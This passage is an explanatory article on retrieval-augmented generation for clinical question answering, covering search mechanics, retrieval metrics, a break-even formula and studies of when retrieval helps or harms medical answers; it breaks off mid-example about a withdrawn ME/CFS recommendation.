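# Retrieval-augmented generation in clinical settings: retrieval quality and the safety of medical answers

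## How a medical AI answers from retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program searches a set of documents, called the source collection, for text relevant to a question. A language model, an AI system that generates text, then uses what was found to write an answer, usually with citations. In medicine, the source collection can hold clinical guidelines, research papers, web pages or one patient's records, and the people asking include doctors, nurses, midwives and patients. The quality of the answer depends on both the search and the writing. If the search returns the wrong page of a guideline, even a fluent model can give wrong advice and cite a real source for it. A busy reader may find this error harder to notice than an invented reference.

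*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers set during training, which makes it hard to revise a single fact or trace where it came from. Lewis and colleagues therefore joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and trained the search and the writing together. They also showed that replacing the copy updates what the system can answer.

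Medical developers add retrieval for much the same reasons. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that guidelines and drug information keep changing after a model's training ends, and that clinicians need to see the evidence behind a recommendation. Retrieval also lets a hospital supply its own protocols. Most of this requires no new training. The developer takes an already trained language model and puts the retrieved text into its prompt, the text the model receives as input.

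### One question, from document to answer

Suppose a 74-year-old had a transient ischemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode, five days ago. Imaging shows that plaque has narrowed the carotid artery, which carries blood through the neck to the brain, by 75% on the side that caused the symptoms. The patient's doctor asks a medical AI whether a surgeon should open the artery and remove the plaque (endarterectomy) or a specialist should thread in a stent, a mesh tube that holds the artery open.

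Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions from two German guidelines. Their software first split one of these, on carotid narrowing, into 490 passages of at most 1,024 characters, cutting only between sentences. The system indexes and retrieves whole passages, so the language model does not receive text outside a retrieved passage unless the neighboring passage is also retrieved. Some developers therefore let passages overlap. The heart-disease system in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* used 500-character passages that overlapped by 100 characters.

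Where a document is split into passages can matter clinically. The English short version of the *S3 guideline on diagnosis, treatment, and aftercare of extracranial carotid stenosis* (Eckstein, Kühnl and colleagues, 2020) lists situations in which surgery may have advantages over stenting, including age over 70. The heading above the list limits it to patients with symptoms, but the recommendation itself does not repeat the limit, so a split between the two would make the list seem to cover everyone over 70.

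Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The system does this once and stores the results. When the doctor asks a question, the same model embeds it, and the system computes how similar that embedding is to each stored one. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores, known as the top-k. Vach and colleagues set k at 5. They reasoned that a larger k might catch more of the needed information but would take more time and money, and could bring in text that makes the language model's answer worse.

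This kind of search is called dense retrieval. One alternative is BM25, a keyword method that scores passages by the words they share with the question. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a language model chose the guideline sections itself. Many systems also add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages.

For the 74-year-old, a good search would return three or four recommendations. For a narrowing of 70–99% after a transient ischemic attack, Eckstein and colleagues recommend surgery in their strongest wording ("should"), as soon as possible within 3 to 14 days of the episode. They give stenting their weakest wording ("may be considered") if the patient's surgical risk is normal, and a stronger one if that risk is high. But two pages earlier, the guideline has a very similar set of recommendations for patients who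 have had no symptoms in the past six months, with the same two procedures and an overlapping range of narrowing, 60–99%. The wording for surgery is weaker there ("should be considered"), and both procedures also require a clinical or imaging finding that points to a raised risk of stroke.

The system then pastes the five passages into the prompt, typically numbering them and adding the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. A careful developer also tells the model to decline to answer when the passages do not contain the necessary information, which is called abstention. The model's choice of which passages to use and cite is called evidence selection. If all goes well, the doctor reads that surgery is the recommended treatment within a given time window, and that stenting is an alternative under stated conditions. Each of these is a supported statement if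 it follows from the passage cited for it.

The model still draws on what it learned in training when it answers from retrieved text. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps with general-knowledge questions, but in a clinic it means that part of a cited answer may come from training data of unknown age, and readers cannot tell which part from the citations alone.

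### What the similarity score measures

An embedding model should place texts with related meanings close together. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, give the example of "cancer" and "neoplasm," two words for the same concept that a plain keyword search would treat as unrelated. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. For a question q and a passage p:

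cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1.

In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, the question is (3, 4) and one passage is (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both embeddings have length 5, so the score is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A second passage, (5, 0), also has length 5, but its sum is 3×5 + 4×0 = 15, so it scores 15/(5×5) = 0.60. The system ranks the first passage higher. The heart-disease system did the same arithmetic with 1,536 numbers per embedding.

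Suppose the passage scoring 0.96 concerns patients without symptoms and the one scoring 0.60 concerns patients like the 74-year-old. The first passage still ranks higher because the formula measures only similarity to the question. It doesn't account for whether a passage is true, how old it is, or whether the patient meets its conditions. A false statement about stenting can score as high as a true one.

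This guideline dates from February 2020, and its age is a problem. *Treatment of carotid stenosis* (Lima, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reviews CREST-2, a pair of trials published in 2025 in patients with a narrowing of at least 70% and no recent symptoms. Adding a stent to intensive drug treatment lowered the four-year rate of the main outcome (any stroke or death in the first weeks, or a later stroke on the same side) from 6.0% to 2.8%. In the surgery trial, the rate was 5.3% with drug treatment alone and 3.7% with surgery added, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the 2020 guideline recommends surgery more strongly than stenting for these patients.

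Preferring the newest document would not solve the problem either. CREST-2 compared surgery and stenting separately with drug treatment, not with each other. In June 2026, the Society for Vascular Surgery's *New Data Presented at VAM26* (2026) announced a study in which long-term stroke and death rates were lower with surgery than with stenting in patients without symptoms. A retrieval system could plausibly rate all three texts as highly relevant to a question about stenting such a patient.

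Similarity scores also call for caution for a more technical reason. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in a family of simple linear models that can be solved exactly, because it depends on regularization, a training setting that restrains the size of a model's numbers. The proof does not cover the much larger embedding models in medical systems, though Steck and colleagues warn that similar effects may make those scores opaque too. At the least, a score of 0.80 has no fixed meaning across embedding models.

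### Scoring a search

To test a search, developers need questions for which they already know the correct passages. They mostly report three measures. Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. Hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the needed information. (Kim and colleagues report its complement, the share of questions with no relevant passage in the top k, as "Miss@k.") Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also accounts for position. Each question scores one divided by the rank of its first correct passage, or zero if the search finds none, and MRR is the average of these scores.

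Suppose three questions each have one correct passage. Search A ranks the correct passage first for the first question and fourth for the second, but doesn't place it in the top 10 for the third. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.42. Search B ranks the correct passages second, second and fourth.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the correct passages | 1, 4, absent | 2, 2, 4 |
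| MRR over the top 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Hit rate at 1 | 33% | 0% |
| Hit rate at 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Hit rate at 10 | 67% | 100% |
| Precision at 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The two searches have the same MRR, but if the language model receives ten passages, search A misses the needed text for one question in three, while search B always includes it. Which measure matters more depends on how the system uses the retrieved passages. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar in which the model receives all three retrieved passages at once. The evaluation therefore uses hit rate and precision, on the grounds that MRR would matter only if the order of the three passages strongly affected the answer. *MedHEB* (2026), a test of medical embedding models, reports the hit rate at 1 and an MRR that counts only the top five results. If the cut-off were three, search A's MRR would fall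 to 0.33.

Studies also define a "correct" passage differently, so their hit rates are seldom comparable. *Verifiable by Construction* counts a hit only when the search returns the exact section from which the question was written. *MAM-AI* grades passages from 0 to 6 and reports one hit rate for passages with any useful content (3 or more) and another for those with complete, specific content (5 or more). Strict definitions can also undercount successful searches. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) accepts only one designated passage from a patient's notes. Because notes repeat information, a search that misses that passage may still have found the same fact elsewhere.

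### Four kinds of system

The simplest source is a fixed store of guidelines, like the one Vach and colleagues built. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, built another from 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. The developer knows every document in the store, but the store covers nothing else and becomes outdated unless somebody updates it.

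Masanneck and colleagues put the same questions to a system with open web search, which looks for pages when it receives a question. Such a system can find a guideline published last week, but it can also find the superseded version or a page by someone with no medical training. They suggest whitelisting, which restricts the search to approved sources such as the academy's website.

A medical literature engine searches research papers. Clinfo.ai, one of the systems He and colleagues survey, searches PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, through its query interface, Entrez. For the carotid question, such an engine might return CREST-2 itself. A guideline committee has already weighed the trials against each other and graded its advice, whereas an engine that retrieves individual papers leaves much of that weighing to the language model and the reader.

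An assistant inside the patient record instead searches one person's notes, letters and results to answer questions such as when the last transient ischemic attack occurred. It has no treatment recommendations to search unless the developer connects it to a second collection. The carotid case requires both collections, because the date in the record determines which half of the guideline applies.

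### Where an error can enter

A fault early in the process usually carries through to the end, because the language model cannot use a passage it never received. Masanneck and colleagues sort the errors they saw in neurology answers by whether they arose in the language model or through retrieval. Following the carotid question step by step gives a finer list:

1. The source collection lacks the right document, or holds an outdated or contradictory one.
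2. Text extraction garbles a table, or splitting separates a recommendation from the heading that limits it.
3. The question leaves out a deciding fact, such as whether the patient has had symptoms.
4. The embedding model scores a passage about the wrong patients or the wrong procedure above the right one.
5. The right passage ranks just below the top-k, or a reranker moves it there.
6. In evidence selection, the language model passes over the right passage and uses a worse one.
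7. The model misreads a threshold, drops a condition or fills a gap from memory. Masanneck and colleagues describe an answer that drew on the right guideline but omitted that the recommended treatment was off-label, meaning outside the drug's approved uses.
8. The answer cites a real passage that does not support the statement.
9. The passages are inadequate and the model answers anyway, where it should have abstained.
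10. The doctor acts on the answer without opening the source.

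## Deciding whether retrieval improves the answers

Most of the errors in that list can occur only when the system searches for documents. A language model that answers without retrieval can't be given the wrong page of a guideline, although it may reproduce an outdated one from its training data. Before choosing documents or an embedding model, a developer therefore has to decide whether to add retrieval. Some published comparisons show large gains from retrieval, others show almost none, and in a few the answers got worse.

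### The break-even hit rate

A simple formula accounts for much of this disagreement. Let r be the hit rate, a the model's accuracy on questions for which the search found the needed passage, and b its accuracy on the rest. The system's overall accuracy is then

A = ra + (1 − r)b

Let c be the accuracy of the same model on the same questions without retrieval. Retrieval helps if A is greater than c. Subtracting b from both sides gives r(a − b) > c − b, and as long as a is larger than b, this means

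r > (c − b) / (a − b)

Suppose two models, when using retrieval, each answer 90% of questions correctly if the search finds the needed passage and 30% if it doesn't. If the first model gets 60% right without retrieval, then retrieval improves its accuracy only when the search finds the passage for more than half of the questions, because (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. If the second gets 85% right without retrieval, the search must find the passage for more than about 92% of them. A search that finds it for 80% would raise the first model's accuracy from 60% to 78% and lower the second's from 85% to 78%.

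These figures are illustrative, and the second calculation is a little unfair to retrieval because it raises c and leaves a and b alone. A stronger model will probably also make better use of a good passage and recover more often from a bad one. The threshold is very sensitive to such changes:

| Accuracy alone (c) | Passage found (a) | Passage not found (b) | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | above 0.50 |
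| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.30 | above 0.92 |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.70 | above 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | anything above 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.30 | no hit rate is enough |

In the fourth row, the model answers as well with useless passages as with none, so even a poor search can only help. In the last row, the model answers worse with the right passage than with none, so improving the search won't fix the problem.

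Real passages are often only partly relevant. For the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery, a passage might recommend surgery but leave out the 14-day window. A developer can add a third term to the formula for such passages, with its own share and accuracy, but must then decide what counts as partly relevant.

The formula also counts abstention as failure, which matters for safety. Suppose the model declines to answer whenever the search misses, so that b = 0, and the hit rate is 60%. With a = 0.9, the system answers 54% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the model alone. Many clinicians would still prefer the system, because it declines 40% of questions and answers only 6% wrongly, whereas the model alone answers 40% wrongly.

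### A large gain: the Düsseldorf neurology questions

The March 2025 neurology study by Masanneck and colleagues in Düsseldorf shows how much retrieval can add when conditions favor it. They chose five clinically relevant points from each of the 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines and wrote two questions on each point, one testing knowledge and one describing a hypothetical patient. They asked each system all 130 questions four times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Two doctors with neurological experience graded each answer against the guideline as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which system had produced it. A third settled their disagreements.

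GPT-4o, the best of the seven models tested without retrieval, answered correctly 60% of the time from memory and 87% with the guideline store. Wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%, which still left 19 out of 520. These included dangerous or seriously incomplete advice as well as failures to answer the question. Retrieval also made GPT-4o more consistent. Its grade varied between attempts on 15 of the 130 questions, down from 33.

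Retrieval also reduced fabricated citations but did not eliminate them. Without retrieval, 42% of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one partly or wholly fabricated source, and even with the guideline store, 14% still did. The graders ignored citations when they judged accuracy, so an answer could count as correct and still cite a paper that does not exist.

The store held exactly the guidelines the questions came from, which Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge may have favored the system that used it. The hit rate, r, was probably very high. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an accuracy of 87% would imply an r of 95%. Thirteen documents would not answer all of a neurology department's real questions. The web-search system, which had no such advantage, was correct 67% of the time. But it used a different model, a version of Llama 3.1 that Masanneck and colleagues did not test without search, so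 its score doesn't show how much retrieval changed the accuracy.

With the guideline store, GPT-4o answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly but 82% of the patient cases. Masanneck and colleagues think this is probably because a case shares less wording with the guideline, which makes the search less precise. For example, a guideline uses the term "apnea test," while a case may describe a patient on a ventilator whose family is waiting for news. This explanation is unproven because the article doesn't report how often the search found the right passages, and cases may also be harder to reason about. However, most of the models without retrieval showed a smaller gap between the two kinds of question, which favors the search explanation.

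The table below summarizes the seven error types that Masanneck and colleagues observed. Where they give one example for both columns, it appears in both.

| Error type | Example arising in the language model | Example arising through retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or conflicting information | Relies on a 2010 brain-death protocol | Merges contradictory guidelines on a hole between the heart's upper chambers |
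| Missing clear cut-offs | Gives 32°C instead of 36°C as the temperature requirement for determining brain death | Repeats an outdated dosage threshold from a retrieved document |
| Ambiguous or contradictory statements | Suggests blood tests and a lumbar puncture without explaining why or how | Leaves conflicting guidelines on Lyme disease of the nervous system unreconciled |
| Misleading context | Correctly names valproate as the epilepsy drug most harmful to a fetus, but adds outdated folic acid advice | Same example |
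| Faulty reasoning, correct conclusion | Gives the right folic acid dose but wrongly claims that epilepsy guidelines do not cover it | Same example |
| Omitted critical details | Overlooks that a patient in a brain-death case is breathing | Finds the right guideline but omits that the treatment is off-label |
| Misread question or non-answer | Summarizes guidelines instead of answering | Replies that the guideline "looks good" and gives no specifics |

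The temperature error is dangerous because cold can suppress the reflexes that a doctor tests for, so a patient at 32°C may appear to have lost brain function that is still there. Here the model supplied the wrong number itself, and retrieving the current guideline could have corrected it. But if the store had also contained a superseded protocol, retrieval could have introduced the same kind of error. Masanneck and colleagues give no counts for the seven types, so the table doesn't show which source of error is more common.

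### Smaller gains for stronger models

All the models in the Düsseldorf study date from 2024 or earlier, and better models have since raised c, the accuracy without retrieval. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* compares GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 on nine sets of biomedical questions, giving each model five worked examples first. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 76.8%. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, GPT-5 scored 95.6%. If such a model scored 97% when the search found the right passage and 70% when it didn't, the search would need a hit rate of about 95% to match the model's accuracy without retrieval.

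The clearest test of whether strong models gain less from retrieval is a study of oral cancer questions. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from a German guideline and tested five models on them, each with and without retrieval. Their search combined BM25 with dense retrieval, reranked the results and passed five passages to the model. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored every answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, with no indication of which system had produced it.

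Retrieval raised the scores of the three weaker models by 0.72 to 0.94 points. GPT-5 gained 0.30 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.36, and neither gain was statistically significant. Their gains may have been smaller partly because they already scored above 4 and had little room to improve. The pattern was weaker on 25 further questions from the same guideline, where DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as the weakest models, and GPT-5 gained 0.64. Both of these gains were significant. How much a strong model needs retrieval may therefore depend on the questions, even within a single guideline.

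The safety results were more uniform. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged fabricated or contradicted content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. For GPT-5, the rate fell from 28% to 4%. A developer who looked only at GPT-5's average accuracy would have missed this drop.

Vollmer and colleagues also asked three surgeons to grade the answers blind, but the blinding failed. Even after software removed the citations, the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time whether an answer had used retrieval. The automated scores only partly avoid this problem, because the team checked them against the same surgeons' grades. Vollmer and colleagues expect that retrieval's accuracy advantage may shrink as models improve, but that the ability to trace a recommendation to a dated guideline will remain useful.

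Vollmer and colleagues' data also show a weakness in the break-even formula. The search recovered 92% of the designated guideline sections in its top five passages. When DeepSeek was given the right section directly, it averaged 4.96 out of 5. If it had done equally well whenever the search succeeded, its average with retrieval would have been at least 0.92 × 4.96 + 0.08 × 1 = 4.64, even with the lowest possible score on every miss. The actual average was 4.44. With only 50 questions, chance may explain some of the difference, but it is more likely that the right section helps less when it is split up or accompanied by four other passages. A developer who estimates a by giving the model only the right section will therefore overestimate it.

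The pattern is similar for examination questions. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Neurological Clinical Reasoning* (Sorka, Gorenshtein and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 305 multiple-choice questions from the Israeli neurology board examinations, with and without passages from a standard neurology textbook. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 cardiology questions, using 123 guideline and textbook documents.

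| Questions | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology boards | o1 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Neurology boards | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Neurology boards | GPT-4o | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Neurology boards | Meditron-70B | 52.9% | 41.2% |
| Neurology boards | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 46.8% | 67.9% |
| Cardiology | DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Cardiology | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% |
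| Cardiology | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% |

In both studies, the best model gained about one point, which could easily be chance. The largest gain, for Llama 3.1 8B, is partly an artifact, because without retrieval that model tended to choose answer A whatever the question, and adding passages stopped this. Meditron, a model trained specifically on medical text, did significantly worse with retrieval. Sorka and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may have conflicted with what the model had learned.

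The benefit of retrieval also depended on how well the collection matched the questions. When Sorka and colleagues used the same textbook for 155 neurology questions from MedQA, GPT-4o still improved, but o1 fell from 96.8% to 94.8% and Llama 3.3-70B from 76.8% to 74.8%. They attribute the weaker results to the specialist textbook, which suited the board examinations better than questions requiring broader medical knowledge.

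On the board questions, Llama 3.3-70B scored 69.5% without retrieval and 73.4% with ordinary retrieval. With the same book, it scored 89.2% when Sorka and colleagues had it break each question into concepts, search for each one separately and check its own answer. The study cannot separate the benefit of the extra searches from that of the extra reasoning. Still, a small gain from a simple search does not prove that the collection is unhelpful.

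### When the passages themselves do harm

The largest negative result comes from *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), which tested five freely downloadable models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four source collections. Retrieval usually changed scores on written-answer questions by no more than one or two points, and it often lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B's score, for example, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection.

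Models given posts from the public forum Yahoo Answers did about as well as models given passages from medical textbooks, which suggests that they took little from either source. Written answers improved most clearly when the collection fitted the task, as when models retrieved PubMed abstracts to answer questions that experts had written from PubMed papers.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether the search was at fault by selecting 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which every search method had found sufficient evidence. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1-70B's score from 41% to between 54% and 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, scored 38% without retrieval and between 35% and 38% with it. For Qwen, a was no higher than c, as in the last row of the first table.

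They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the same evidence. Accuracy fell below the no-retrieval score in all 20 combinations of model and search method, and Llama 3.1-70B dropped from 66% to 26% with BM25. Most scores were below what random guessing among three options would give, so the models may have been favoring one wrong option or failing to answer in the required form. A system that gives the model five passages would not normally include 20 irrelevant ones, so the test exaggerates the danger. But it shows that raising k until the right passage is retrieved does not guarantee a correct answer.

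Results for small models on licensing-style questions conflict. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports no significant gain from textbook retrieval for two models with four billion parameters, but a gain of 6.8 percentage points from switching from the general model to its medically trained counterpart. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares 40 configurations on MedQA with a textbook collection. It reports that retrieval improved accuracy significantly and that medically trained models used the evidence better than general ones, the opposite of what happened to Meditron. A team planning to run a small model locally should therefore test its own candidate rather than rely on the model's size or medical label.

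### Rare cases and recent models

A strong model can still have a low c if the questions are obscure enough. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients whose care fell outside standard guidelines. They chose reports from after 2022 with few citations, changed details such as the patient's age, and had physicians check every question. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, answered 56% correctly from memory and about 82% when given five retrieved reports.

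With c = 0.56, and assuming a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 as before, retrieval would break even at a hit rate of 43%, or lower if misses did less harm. Even a mediocre search could therefore be good enough, which matters because most of the 15 search models that Lee and colleagues tried ranked the correct report first less than half the time. The test favors retrieval in that the collection of 53,617 reports always contained the one from which the question came, whereas a doctor with an unprecedented patient may find no match. GPT-5.2 both helped write the questions and graded the answers, although physicians who checked a sample of its grades agreed with them 93% of the time.

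Even with the correct report in the prompt, GPT-5.2 got some questions wrong. In more than 40% of those errors, the main fault was one that better search cannot correct. The model did a different task from the one set, for instance by recommending several further treatments when the question asked for the next step.

Where the relevant guidance is well established, recent models have less to gain from retrieval. Széll, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, tested models on 34 questions about anesthesia for orthopedic surgery. They pasted the relevant guideline excerpts into the prompt, so search errors could not affect the results. An automated judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of human experts 79.4% of the time without the excerpts and 91.2% with them. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 95.1% and 97.1%. The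 judge was also GPT-5.2, and it tended to favor whichever answer came second. GPT-5.2 had little room to improve on this measure because it was already at 95.1% without the excerpts.

Evidence on even newer models is thin. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, but the task is writing clinical notes, not answering questions. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4's composite score was 0.515 without retrieval and 0.527 with it, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

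### Making the comparison fair

Some reported effects of retrieval come from comparisons that also changed something else. In *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment. They concluded that retrieval improved usability but not accuracy. Only one of the studies used retrieval, in a chatbot rated by 20 caregivers. The chatbot scored 83.8 on a usability questionnaire, against 72.5 for ordinary ChatGPT. But it ran on GPT-4 and the comparison system ran on the older GPT-3.5, so the newer model may explain some of the usability gain. The review lists only usability results for this study, so it is weak evidence about whether retrieval affects accuracy.

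Instructions can distort a comparison in the same way. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions that patients might ask after surgery. Overall accuracy rose from 68% to 91.3% with retrieval. But 50 of the questions were emergencies or deliberately off-topic requests, where the right response was to send the patient for help or decline. The retrieval system had instructions for these situations, while the baseline received only the question. On the questions about postoperative care, retrieval alone did not significantly beat the baseline; only retrieval combined with further training did.

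A developer can avoid these problems by running the same model, with the same instructions, on the same local questions under four conditions. Running it without passages gives c, and running it with the passages the search returns gives A. Running it with hand-picked correct passages sets an upper limit on what better search could achieve, and running it with the search results after removing any correct ones gives an estimate of b. The questions should include recent changes in guidance, since GPT-4o without retrieval did worse on the newer guidelines in the Düsseldorf study and fabricated more sources for the one published in 2024. For each condition, the developer should count wrong answers and abstentions separately. If hand-picked passages do not raise accuracy or reduce wrong answers, a better embedding model will not do so either.

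## Choosing, updating and protecting the source documents

A search can return only what the source collection holds, so the choice of documents limits the hit rate before anyone compares embedding models. Let v be the share of real questions that at least one document in the collection answers, and s the hit rate on those questions. The overall hit rate is then

r = v × s

Suppose an open web search covers 95% of a neurology department's questions but finds the right passage for only 70% of those, because blogs and news pages compete with the guidelines. Its hit rate is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. A store of approved guidelines that covers 75% of the questions and finds the right passage for 95% of those has a hit rate of about 71%. If its coverage fell below 70%, the store would do worse than the web search. These figures are invented, but a developer can estimate a collection's coverage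 by gathering a few weeks of clinicians' questions and checking by hand how many it could answer.

### What the system may search

| Property | What to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who issued the text, and whether a committee weighed the evidence | A clinic's advertisement for stents ranks beside a guideline |
| Country | Whether the advice fits local rules, drugs and services | A German clinic receives American advice |
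| Patient group | Age, pregnancy, symptoms, other diseases | Advice for patients without symptoms reaches one who has had a stroke |
| License | Whether the developer may copy, index and display the text | The best source is missing, or present without permission |
| Date | When the advice took effect, and whether anything has replaced it | A withdrawn recommendation looks current |
| Coverage | Which real questions the collection cannot answer | The language model fills the gap from memory |

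Authoritative sources do not guarantee good answers. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence, a medical literature engine for health professionals, returned to 150 prompts. No reference was confirmed as fabricated, and most were recent and high-impact, but the study did not test whether they supported the answers. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarizes a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models outscored both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another specialist product, on every evaluation.

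The country a source document comes from matters because national bodies can interpret the same trial differently. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome), a long-term illness in which exertion makes symptoms worse. NICE, the guideline body for England, rules out cognitive behavioral therapy as a primary treatment. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, appraised data from the same trial and reports a short-term benefit from the therapy.

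The most up-to-date sources often have restrictive licences. Specialty societies may take years to revise a guideline (*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, 2026), whereas the publishers of reference works such as *BMJ Best Practice* and UpToDate revise them continuously. But a hospital's subscription may let its doctors read these works without letting a developer copy them into an index. If the developer uses only free text, the contents of the collection depend as much on what publishers give away as on what clinicians need.

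Chen also tried to measure how much a narrow collection harms answers. ARCagent answers ME/CFS questions using 1,706 passages, and a language model scored its answers to 1,200 questions. The score was 95.3% with the full collection, 93.3% without the 58 German passages and 91.9% without any guidelines. The underlying model, Grok-4.20, scored 91.1% with no retrieval, so the German passages, 3% of the collection, apparently accounted for almost half of the gain. However, when three medical graduate students rated answers blind, ARCagent scored 93.6% and Grok-4.20 alone scored 94.1%. Since the students' ratings showed no gain from the whole collection, a two-point drop in the automated score is weak evidence that removing part of it makes answers worse.

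### Limiting a web search to approved sites

Whitelisting gives a developer some control over sources without the work of building a store. The Düsseldorf group tested it in a second study, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, published October 2025). They reused their 130 neurology questions to test three models from the AI search company Perplexity. They asked each model every question four times on the open web and four times with the search limited to aan.com and neurology.org, the domains of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. They also asked OpenEvidence each question four times. Doctors graded all 3,640 answers blind, as in the first study.

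| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, two approved domains |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence answered 82% correctly. Whitelisting brought Sonar, the most basic of the three, almost level with the unrestricted Sonar-Pro.

Poor sources mattered most for Sonar, the weakest model. If a Sonar answer cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog, a news site or a general health portal, its odds of a higher grade were halved (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.37–0.66). For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, halving the odds would lower that chance to 43%. Citing an academy or *Neurology* journal document roughly doubled the odds. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source made a significant difference.

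These odds show only a correlation. If guidelines barely cover a question, the search may return blogs instead, and the question may also be harder to answer. The comparison in the table is stronger evidence because each model answered the same questions with and without the restriction.

Whitelisting did much less to prevent wrong answers, the category that included potentially harmful advice. The graders gave 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for an inaccurate one and 2 for a correct one, so the average grade equals 1 plus the share correct minus the share wrong. For both stronger models, the average grade and the share correct each rose by 0.08. The share wrong must therefore have stayed almost the same, and the gain came from incomplete or slightly mistaken answers becoming correct. Only Sonar's share of wrong answers clearly fell, by about a third from 12%.

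The test also favored whitelisting, because the questions came from guidelines that the academy publishes on the approved sites. Those sites covered nearly all the material tested, so the study could not show what happens when the answer is elsewhere. Masanneck and colleagues argue that the sources' authority mattered more than the particular sites, since OpenEvidence performed similarly without being tied to them. But its score of 82% is closer to the stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web than to their 88% and 89% with whitelisting. They propose a better test that would keep the American questions but whitelist European guidelines.

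### How a withdrawn recommendation reaches the answer

A whitelist approves a site, not each version of the documents on it. NICE's 2007 guideline on ME/CFS recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in fixed steps. Its 2021 replacement rules this treatment out. In simplified wording, a doctor's question and the two recommendations might be:

- **Question:** Should I offer graded exercise therapy to someone with mild ME/CFS?
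- **2007:** Offer graded exercise therapy to people with mild or moderate ME/CFS.
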